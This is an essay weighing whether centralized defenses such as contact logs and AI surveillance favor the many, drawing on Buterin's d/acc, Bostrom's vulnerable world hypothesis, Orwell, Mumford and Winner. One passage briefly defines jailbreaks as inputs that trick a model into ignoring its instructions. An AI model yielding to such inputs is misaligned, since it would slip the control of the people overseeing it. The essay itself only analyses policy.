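# Centralized AI defenses and whether they favor the many

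## What makes a technology defensive, and what makes a defense centralized

A technology is defensive if it reduces the harm attackers can do by more than it increases anyone's ability to attack, as vaccines and software patches do. Some defenses are distributed, meaning that many independent people or organizations can own, run, inspect and refuse them. Others are centralized, meaning that one or a few organizations control how the defense operates, who holds its data or what rules it follows. A centralized defense protects people but also gives power to whoever controls it, and writers on technology policy disagree about whether such a system should count as defensive.

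Two defenses against the same pandemic can differ both in how well they work against the virus and in who gains power over whom. If a café owner buys an air filter, her customers breathe in less virus. The manufacturer learns nothing about who sat at which table, and it is hard to think of a way to hurt anyone with the filter. A state could instead log everyone's contacts, so that health officials can find the people an infected person has met and ask them to stay at home. This system might well stop more infections than the filter, because it also covers people who would never have bought one. But an interior ministry could use the same log to find out who met a journalist last Tuesday.

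### The cost of attacking and the cost of defending

Researchers assess how protective a technology is using the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of preventing or absorbing the attack. The idea comes from military studies. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has spent $1 billion on its border and an invader would have to spend $3 billion to get through, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the easier job. A technology favors defense if it raises the ratio.

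Pandemics fit this scheme awkwardly, since a virus that jumped from an animal has no attacker behind it. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum essay on the meaning of "defensive", addresses this by placing tools against deliberate attack in a narrow class within a broader one that also includes tools like fire sprinklers. Air filters belong to the broad class, and they would also work against an engineered pathogen.

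Whether a technology favors attack or defense can depend on how much both sides spend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. For example, when both sides have barely looked for software flaws, a little more searching by each mostly turns up flaws the other hasn't seen, and an attacker needs only one. Once both have searched hard, the defender has found and patched nearly all the flaws.

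That result assumes that defenders spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI changes security for organizations that lag behind in cyberdefense, points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. This is a weakness of many distributed defenses. Air filters clean only the rooms whose owners bought one, whereas a central authority can also protect people who never did. This is a respectable argument for centralization, even for someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe.

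The second term, dual use, concerns harm that comes from the protective tool itself. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms-control and export-control specialists still use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. More broadly, it covers anything with a good main purpose and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Software that searches code for flaws is dual use because it can help a maintainer find flaws to patch or an intruder find flaws to exploit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use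 AI tools in cyber operations.

Even the broad sense does not quite fit the contact log. People who worry about dual use usually have in mind an outsider who copies, steals or repurposes a tool against its makers' wishes. A ministry that uses the log against journalists already has access to it, and may have wanted that use from the start. So the "anyone" in the definition of a defensive technology above, whose ability to attack must not grow too much, has to include the operator. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of research that makes AI models resistant to jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Researchers do this work for good safety reasons, but it also helps a dictator who installs monitoring models in every device sold in his country, since his subjects cannot trick the models either. The essay concludes that defensive technologies preserve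 a status quo, and that their worth depends on whether that status quo deserves to be preserved. This seems overstated for air filters, since few people want to change society by spreading disease, but it is about right for monitoring systems.

Differential technological development is the best-known principle for choosing which technologies to advance, but it doesn't specify who operates them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 and restated it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019): slow down dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that lower it. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because it is still better to have the protection before the weapon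 or, if that is impossible, soon after it.

Bostrom would have people stay away from laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. The technologies he would boost, which he calls "predominantly protective", include more efficient monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of covert weapons programs. Both involve surveillance, but Bostrom sorts technologies here by their effect on risk, regardless of who does the watching, so a contact log could qualify as easily as a filter. Later in the same paper he says that surveillance can entrench a despot, but he treats that as a separate harm to weigh against the benefit.

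### Operation, information and rules

"Centralized" is a vague word because at least three parts of a defense can be central: its operation (who runs the system and can switch it off), its information (who sees the data), and its rules (who decides what the system detects or blocks). The state holds all three in the opening example's contact log, but in practice a defense is often centralized in some of these ways and not others.

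A defense can be centralized in who operates it without being centralized in who sets its rules or holds its data. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. A few firms would then own all the machines. But a legislature, a panel of virologists from several countries or the firms themselves could write the list of sequences the firms must refuse to make, and the firms would not necessarily have to pool their customers' orders in one database.

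Information about how people use a technology can be centralized even when its operation is not. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the photocopier as a fairly democratic machine that Soviet dissidents used to spread forbidden texts. Anyone can own one and copy what they like. But some copiers include fingerprinting technology that can link a printout to a particular machine and even to the person who operated it. Whoever can read those marks can learn something about every user of these copiers without operating the machines or restricting what people copy.

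Payment cards are centrally controlled through their rules. Shops own the terminals and thousands of banks issue the cards, but a few card companies can decide which sales go through. Stanley complains that they block payments by sexually oriented businesses and by journalists whom government officials dislike.

These are different powers, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. Breaking up the operator, for example, leaves a shared database in place, and encrypting that database doesn't stop a single official from editing a blocklist. People who object that a defense is "too centralized" may therefore want quite different changes, so it helps to ask which power they mean.

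### What AI does to the price of watching

For most of history, the main limit on monitoring was staff. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) imagines police officers stationed around the clock on every block and in every park and store, recording what people wear and whom they are with in a searchable database. Stanley points out that no city would pay for this, because almost nothing happens in most places. Cameras did not remove the limit, because somebody still had to watch the footage. An NZ Herald article on the ACLU report *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* cites the US Justice Department's view that this job is "boring and mesmerising" and that viewers stop concentrating after about 20 minutes.

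Software can monitor video without the lapses in attention that come with boredom. Engineers have worked on such software for years, and Stanley argues that the techniques behind large language models, the systems that power chatbots, are now making it much more capable. A model that can summarize a document can also sort intercepted messages or find unusual entries in a computer network's traffic records, work that once took many analysts. Some AI surveillance tools are already on the market. In July 2025 the ACLU reported that the surveillance company Flock was using AI to flag people to the police when their movement patterns looked "suspicious".

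Bostrom described an extreme version in 2019. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck-worn tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and a human officer looks at the feed only when the software flags something suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he estimates, continuous monitoring of the whole world population would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about future prices. Having software screen the feeds first matters more than the price, because the number of officers then depends on the number of alarms and hardly at all on the number of citizens.

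A cheaper system also employs fewer people, and those people were a check of sorts on the government, because clerks can leak and policemen can refuse orders. A government that needs a hundred thousand informers has to keep a hundred thousand people more or less on its side. If software does most of the work, a ruler needs the cooperation of fewer people.

### An older argument about tools and power

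Versions of this worry predate AI. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Orwell argued that ages tend toward despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He granted that this rule had exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and muskets and hand-grenades inherently democratic. Muskets could arm a revolution because people could make them almost anywhere. Only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, so he expected a few unconquerable super-states and a long "peace that is no peace".

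Orwell argued that cheap weapons favor the common people. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralized police state, but it might also have plunged the world back into barbarism. His rule applies fairly well to air filters, which are comparable to muskets, but less well to surveillance. Cameras and software are getting cheaper every year, which by his reasoning should help the common people. But in monitoring, who can combine the data matters more than who can afford the device, so one more camera is far more useful to an agency that already has a million of them and a database to match.

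The American critic Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, looked at whole systems of production, whereas Orwell had looked at weapons. Mumford saw two kinds of technology that had coexisted since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small in scale and directed by the craftsman or farmer who uses it. It is relatively weak, but resourceful and durable. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organized thousands of people into work armies and military armies. It is immensely powerful but unstable, because the whole system could break down if one link in the chain of command was missing. Mumford thought automation had cured this weakness by freeing the system from its dependence on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient" human parts. He was writing about the computers of the early 1960s, but his description closely fits the reduction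 in surveillance staff.

He also conceded that people go along with the system because the goods it delivers are real, and he called the bargain "a magnificent bribe". Protection from a pandemic would be one such good, and the power it creates does not make it worth less to the person it keeps alive.

Mumford's categories are broad, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against them. Winner's distinction in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is easier to apply. He defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and describes two ways a technology can be political. In the first, a particular design settles a dispute or shifts power within a community, whether or not anyone meant it to. His best example is the mechanical tomato harvester. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in California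 fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though nobody had plotted this. In the same way, a health ministry with good intentions could build a contact log that shifts power to whoever runs the ministry ten years later.

In the second way, a technology appears to require a certain political arrangement, or at least to be strongly compatible with one. Nuclear power is the usual example. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on it might be possible only in a totalitarian state. France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and remains a democracy, so Hayes's claim looks wrong. A weaker claim holds, since a reactor does need guards, security clearances and a chain of command. Arguments about centralized defenses often confuse requiring a political arrangement with being compatible with one, which are very different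 claims. Winner also points out that the choice of a technology's design features is often as important as the choice of whether to adopt it. Similarly, Stanley argues that broadcast television lends itself to despotic government, but that independent control, free speech rights and competition can make it safe enough.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in his program d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration) for building defenses that protect the many without giving a few people power over them. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, by contrast, gives a reason to centralize some defenses. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger, and that only close central oversight could then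 stop some attacks.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, gives a pessimistic assessment of defensive acceleration because the defenses would have to work in every relevant domain, which is a very strong requirement. Its open questions include how to design surveillance that reduces large-scale risks with minimal risk of abuse.

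## The test of whether a defense favors the many

Buterin proposed d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which he published in November, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that technology had done far more good than harm, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit alone will not lead it in a good direction. He also disagreed with many of the people who worry about dangerous technology, because too many of their plans give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

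The "acc" in d/acc stands for acceleration and comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up nearly all technology. The "d" stands for four words. Defense means making it harder to attack people, where an attack is anything that goes against their interests and that they feel a need to react to. Differential refers to Bostrom's principle of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Decentralization is about who holds power, and means that people should be able to defend themselves without relying on a large central body, while democracy is about who makes the decisions.

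Decentralization and democracy often go together, but a system can have one without the other. An elected government can run a highly centralized defense. The Ethereum community used to gauge opinion with Carbonvote, a poll that weighted each vote by how much ether the voter held. Any holder could take part, but a few wealthy ones dominated the outcome.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, proposes building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without "handing over more power to centralized authorities". His models are Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons (provinces), and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where many peoples long lived outside any state. His counterexample is the feudal lord in his castle. Villagers who took shelter there were safer from raiders, but they owed the lord labor and obedience. They could do little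 about it, because the castle walls also protected the lord from them.

Buterin argues for combining defense, decentralization and democracy, and acceleration by describing what happens when each is missing. Without defense, people spread powerful technology widely and don't much care what it is good for. This may prevent a world dictatorship by whichever tribe they fear, but attacking stays easy, so there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as everyone's protector and never stepping down. Without decentralization and democracy, safety comes from central control, as with the tags in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, and Buterin objects that the center is often the source of the risk. Without acceleration, people try to slow technology down. He thinks this gives up too much, since growth has done people so much good, and is also unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead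 unless a totalitarian government stops them. He grants that it can work for a while, citing the limited spread of nuclear weapons.

### Easy defense and liberal politics

Buterin claims that decentralized, democratic and liberal societies do best when defense is easy, and he calls this tie "inherent." When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed eventually by rule of the strongest. One reason for the tie is that a community able to hold off invaders by itself doesn't have to submit to a protector.

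Buterin found another reason while advising Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds public projects and gives extra money to those with many donors. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community thought harmful. He suggested letting donors pay to take money away from a project, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are much worse at punishing harm than at rewarding good work. Mob justice is the usual example. Even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about punishment to a central board for this reason.

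Defensive technology can make some of these decisions unnecessary. If computers are more secure, the police have less reason to violate people's privacy to catch each hacker. If people can block what they don't want to read, they have less reason to fight over censorship, and faster vaccines leave less reason to go after individual superspreaders. Buterin admits that this doesn't work everywhere, since nobody wants to wear body armor all the time. But it is a better argument than the one about invaders, because present-day systems offer some evidence for it. His best example is email, where providers found spam hard to keep out, a few large companies now dominate, and running your own mail server has become very difficult.

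Vitalik Buterin's historical evidence is thinner. In *My techno-optimism* he attributes Swiss freedom partly to mountains and partly to clever politics, and the independence of Zomia largely to mountains. In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he added a contrast from the historian Sarah Paine. Island powers that live by sea trade, such as Britain, tend to become open and democratic, whereas on the Mongolian steppe a people must conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to make the world more like mountains and rivers and less like the steppe.

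These cases illustrate the claim but don't test it, and counterexamples show that easy defense at most helps a country become liberal. Afghanistan is mountainous but not liberal, and Japan is a group of islands whose shoguns forbade their subjects to leave for over two centuries. Denmark is flat but among the most liberal countries. Even Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971.

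The castle is a bigger problem for the claim, because it also made defense easy, yet the politics around it were feudal. So it matters who finds defense easy. Mountains shelter everyone who lives in them, and nobody controls that protection. A technology usually has an owner, who can charge for it, change it or switch it off. The history therefore supports Buterin's link between defense and freedom only for defenses that protect people as mountains do, not for defensive technology in general.

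Buterin mostly argues that easy defense favors liberal politics, but some of his points suggest that liberal politics also helps defense. His 2025 essay says that much of biotechnology depends on shared data, and that people will often share theirs only if they are confident it will be used for a single purpose. Limits on whoever controls the data would then give defenders more of it to work with. He also told 80,000 Hours that if hobbyists and foreign agencies can all run open-source tools for detecting outbreaks, no government could hide an outbreak on its own territory. Both points are plausible, but they don't show that liberal societies are better defended overall, since a central authority can also collect data from people who would never have volunteered it.

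### Four questions to ask of a defense

A defense favors the many if it protects many people without giving a few people power over them. The idea is Buterin's, but the phrase "favors the many" and the division into four questions below are not. This report separates the questions because a defense can do well on one and badly on another.

- Whom does the defense protect?
- Who controls it?
- Who can inspect it or refuse it?
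- What could the controller do with it against the people it protects?

Here are rough answers for three familiar defenses.

| | Encrypted messaging | Vaccine | City wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Anyone with a phone, including criminals | People who take it, and often people near them | People inside, but not the farmers outside |
| Controller | Nobody for the mathematics, usually a company for the app | Manufacturer and regulators, up to the injection | Whoever holds the gates |
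| Inspection and refusal | Experts can check open code; users can leave if their friends leave too | Scientists can check published trials; patients can refuse unless the law compels them | Anyone can look at it; residents can refuse it only by moving away |
| Possible use against the protected | Send out an altered app that leaks messages | Withhold it | Lock people in or out |

The answers about inspection overstate how much control most people have. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that technology puts control in the hands of toolmakers even when the tools are open source. He could in principle modify his open-source browser, but in practice he has to take what he gets, and he thinks most people cannot fully opt out of Apple, Google and Microsoft. He is right, but a right to inspect is still useful to people who will never exercise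 it, because one programmer who finds a back door in a messaging app can warn all of its users.

It can be hard to tell what counts as an attack. Nielsen notes that a group with a vaccine can kill people by withholding it, which obviously doesn't make the vaccine an offensive technology. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but concedes that this is tricky too, because people who mislead others often sincerely believe they are doing those people good. Asking what the controller could do avoids this difficulty, since the answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

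The power to withhold a vaccine also ends once a person has been injected. No company can switch off the immunity of a customer who criticizes it, whereas the maker of a messaging app can change the app every week. A defense delivered once therefore gives its controller less power than one the controller has to keep running. Spreading out production would reduce that power further. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that some existing vaccines need such complicated ingredients that only two or three places can make them, and that he hopes for simpler nasal vaccines that a "bio printer" in every village could produce.

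Whether a wall favors the many depends almost entirely on who controls its gates. A town council and a feudal lord can build with the same stone and masons. East Germany's government called the Berlin Wall an antifascist protection rampart, but built it to keep its own citizens in.

### Three readings of the test

If the health ministry's contact log ended an epidemic months early and no official had yet misused it, it would protect nearly everyone. But one ministry would still control it, nobody could refuse it, and a later government could use it to find its opponents. Whether the log counts as a defensive technology depends on what role the criterion of favoring the many plays.

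Favoring the many could be part of the definition of "defensive". The log would then not be defensive, however many lives it saved. Under the ordinary definition, it could still qualify if it saved enough lives, because that definition counts the operator as a possible attacker but weighs the new harm he could do against the harm the system prevents. The stricter definition would stop officials from winning an argument by calling their surveillance "defense". But two people who agreed on every fact about the log could still argue over whether the word "defensive" applies, and it would be awkward to say that the log protected anyone.

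The criterion could also be a condition separate from being defensive. The log would then be defensive but fail the criterion, so anyone who follows d/acc should build something else, no matter how many infections the log prevents.

Alternatively, the concentration of power could be one drawback to weigh among others. The contact log would then count as defensive, and a deadly enough epidemic would justify it despite the power it gives the ministry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, leans this way about AI, worrying about centralized authority but thinking it may be acceptable given the risks. He attributed his trust in governments to a childhood in well-run Australia, and Buterin answered that he himself is from "Mother Russia". Buterin suggested judging the drawback differently, by imagining that a major government picked at random takes over. The same exercise works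 for the contact log.

Buterin's texts don't settle on one reading, but they mostly rule out making the criterion part of the meaning of "defensive". He points toward that reading in one sentence near the end of his 2025 essay, where he says that the "defense" part of d/acc lets people improve their lives without infringing on others' freedom to do the same. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he describes defensive acceleration without decentralization as an approach that some people hold and he rejects, which would be a contradiction in terms if "defensive" already implied decentralized. His short definition of d/acc joins its two requirements with "and", which best fits treating the criterion as a separate condition.

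He doesn't apply the condition strictly, though. He calls centralized control a spectrum, and objects even to its mild end, such as vaccine and food companies that resist public scrutiny. But in *My techno-optimism* he says that d/acc tries to avoid centralization as "the go-to solution", which leaves room for exceptions. He would accept some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later, and in 2025 he outlined a switch, jointly controlled by international bodies, that could pause AI hardware. He also praises the satellite internet service Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, although a single company operates it and could turn it off. In practice, he treats the concentration of power as a very serious harm that a large enough danger can outweigh.

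It is hard to say how strongly the public objects to central control of advanced AI. In late 2023 Buterin ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather have one body, such as a company, government or international organization, monopolize advanced AI or have everyone wait ten more years for it. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the nine polls. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want an alternative to state-run money. Their distrust of central bodies is therefore unsurprising, and the polls are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks.

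### Objections to the test

A tool that everyone can use is also available to attackers. Encryption hides dissidents and terrorist cells equally well. Depending on its design, a machine that lets every village print a vaccine might also let someone print something harmful. Buterin notes that a customer can already send a genetic sequence to a laboratory and receive the result within five days. His answer is to favor tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, an approach that works well for air filters.

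Encryption is harder, but Buterin has a partial reply in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove one fact about themselves, such as their citizenship, and reveal nothing else. A social network could use these proofs to penalize a user for abuse without learning who the user is. That may be enough against spam and harassment, where losing an account hurts, but it would not deter someone who plans to release a virus.

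A more basic objection is that people's freedom depends on widespread means of attack and has little to do with defense. According to this argument, the strong can always find some way to hurt the weak, and they hold back only when the weak can hurt them in return. A peasant with a gun could kill a knight, so rulers had to take peasants seriously. Orwell held a similar view of muskets. On this view, defensive technology may even make things worse, because it also protects rulers from the people they mistreat. It also protects ordinary people less than they think, because a secret policeman who can't break their encryption can beat the password out of them.

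Most of these objections have good replies. Somalia and Afghanistan have had plenty of guns, and the result was civil war. The gun may also deserve less credit than claimed, since modern states needed their citizens' taxes and skills as well as their military service. Even a brutal regime cannot read ten million people's messages by beating them one at a time, so encryption still prevents mass surveillance. Muskets also killed people one at a time, whereas if the widespread weapon is an engineered virus, any single owner can kill a great many people who never threatened him. Fear of retaliation won't restrain an owner who expects to die or stay anonymous.

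The objection is right, however, that a defense that mainly shields rulers from the ruled, as the castle did, can leave people less free than they would be with no defense. That is a reason to ask whom a defense protects before asking how well it works.

The practical objection is that d/acc depends on builders choosing to follow it. Buterin reported this objection himself to 80,000 Hours: what does "should" even mean when investors want money and governments want votes at the next election? Nielsen argues that safety is in some respects a public good, which markets undersupply because the people who provide it can't charge everyone who benefits, and that an appeal to values doesn't change this. He thinks the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin admits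 that his second requirement makes this problem worse, because a company that gives up central control often gives up its business model too.

Builders can also adopt the label without changing what they do. Buterin has seen this happen at Ethereum. When he writes that something would be good to do, people describe whatever they were already doing as part of his vision. The four questions help a little because they are about control and refusal, and a company can't answer them by pointing to its good intentions.

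Buterin has three replies about incentives, and none of them fully works. He can point to Ethereum, where the share of the network running its most popular software, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent to under 45. He credits deliberate effort and social pressure, and says the market would not have done it by itself. But Ethereum's developers already cared about decentralization, unlike people in most industries.

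Buterin also wants better ways of funding public goods, which now depends partly on luck. Balvi, a fund that pays for open-source work against airborne diseases, got its money from a large gift of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency that Buterin had received. He gave much of it away for Covid relief in India, expecting the coins to bring in perhaps $25 million. They brought in about $470 million, and part of that went to Balvi. Gitcoin's more systematic method tends to reward popular, visible projects and give nothing to the obscure software that everyone depends on.

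Buterin's strongest proposal is legal liability. If an AI hacks a company's machines and uses them in a catastrophic attack, the company would have to pay, so every owner of a computer or a laboratory would have a reason to secure it. This would affect even builders who have never heard of d/acc. But liability relies on courts and a state that can enforce their judgments, and Buterin says it would not restrain militaries or others above the law.

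Nielsen's deeper worry is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and would be trivially easy to make if people knew how. This worry would remain even if every builder followed the program. He considers d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but only a good start if they do, because he doubts that anything except continued ignorance could keep people safe.

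## The vulnerable-world argument for central oversight

Nielsen's recipes for ruin are close to what Bostrom calls a black ball. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent. They also cannot uninvent a technology.

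In these terms, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. To avoid devastation, civilization would then have to leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know how bad a disaster must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

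Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. For example, every state forbids murder, but none has eliminated it. Second, states also lack a reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

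### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If he had persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have worked out the reason, as would scientists abroad. The government could then have confiscated batteries and window panes, but people would have hidden some batteries, and bits of glass would have lain around for years. Sooner or later nihilists, extortionists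 and the merely curious would have blown up many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the authorities keep some order with informers, frequent raids and on-the-spot executions for owning forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, would make devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single attack would do, the harder the technology can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization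 would probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom also describes dangers that don't depend on unusual people, such as weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or pollution to which everyone contributes a little. Watching individuals helps much less against these dangers. He suggests that stronger domestic control could make war between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

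### The argument step by step

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but his case for central oversight runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody may discover a technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with things that are widely available.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it, whatever it cost them.
3. Deterrence, secrecy, control of materials and protective technology may all fail to stop them.
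4. In that case, civilization survives only if the police stop almost every attempt before the attacker can carry it out.
5. An attack from one badly policed country could devastate all the others, so some form of global governance must make every state police its people this closely.

If all five premises hold, nothing short of near-perfect preventive policing everywhere would protect civilization from such a technology.

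Bostrom doubts each alternative for a different reason. Fear of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Secrecy at best delays the danger, since other scientists will rediscover what one scientist hides. Controls on materials work for uranium but would not work for something as common as glass. Protective technology may arrive too late or never, and he suspects that nothing will ever protect a city from a nuclear explosion.

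Bostrom also argues that states might have to build a surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby, because it would take many years to build and a new threat might leave governments only hours or days to respond. For example, a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could misuse it. Bostrom calls such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that this is a risk, but argues that a system built carefully in a calm period might forestall a worse one that a government would throw together in a crisis.

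### How many attempts the police could miss

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million of today's 8.2 billion people is 8,200. Suppose each of them tries once to cause devastation, the attempts succeed or fail independently, and a single success is enough, as with the pathogen. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting past the police, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)^8,200. For that chance to be 99 percent, *p* must be about 0.0000012, so the police can miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

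| Share of attempts the police stop | Successes to expect | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | Nearly 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.82 | 56% |
| 99.999% | 0.082 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0082 | 0.8% |

If a new group of 8,200 people made their attempts every year, and the police had a 99 percent chance of stopping everyone in each group, there would be about a 40 percent chance of at least one success within fifty years.

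Policing can be much less reliable if devastation takes many successful attacks. Suppose each home-made nuclear bomb killed a million people. Killing 15 percent of humanity would take about 1,200 bombs, so police who stopped 86 percent of 8,200 attempts would keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold. The economic damage might still count as devastation. If losing a hundred cities were enough to halve world GDP for a decade, police would have to stop about 99 percent of attempts. That is demanding, but far less so than a limit of one miss in 800,000. The case for near-perfect policing therefore rests mostly on pathogens and other weapons that spread by themselves, even though Bostrom's most vivid example is a bomb.

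### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates how such policing might work with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which people wear tags around their necks. If software flagged a wearer, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" could ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People could take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Encrypted messaging would not protect people, because the cameras would capture what they typed and read on their screens.

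Bostrom uses Orwellian names intentionally, but he also includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and people monitor the officers. In a footnote, he suggests sending an anonymized feed to a hundred random citizens, who would pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating. A more limited version would put tags only on people the authorities had listed as a special concern.

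Bostrom estimated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, or "less than 1 per cent" of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was a little under $90 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2 percent of it, slightly more than he claimed. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the cost about 0.8 percent, which is consistent with his claim. Since then the economy has grown faster than the population. At $140 each, covering 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion, just under 1 percent of world GDP at market rates and a little over half a percent at purchasing-power parity.

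Market rates are probably the better guide for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power is probably better for the officers' wages. A world average also hides how much the burden would vary between countries. In the poorest, $140 would be a large share of annual output per person, which is only a few hundred dollars, so richer countries would have to cover most of the bill. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at this price, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, but he doesn't give separate costs for the tags, data centers or staff.

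### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom's summary for policymakers says that a general capacity to deal with black-ball inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. This gives some grounds to critics, who often read the paper as a proposal to build the Panopticon, but he presents surveillance as what safety would require if such an invention exists. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

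He also gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He says the hypothesis provides a reason in its favor, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That reason supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, not watching people for tax evasion or unpopular opinions.

Besides entrenched despots, Bostrom lists other dangers of central oversight. An intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else, and people who believed that everything they did was being recorded might become bland and conventional. He also mentions benefits apart from preventing catastrophe, including less crime and milder punishments.

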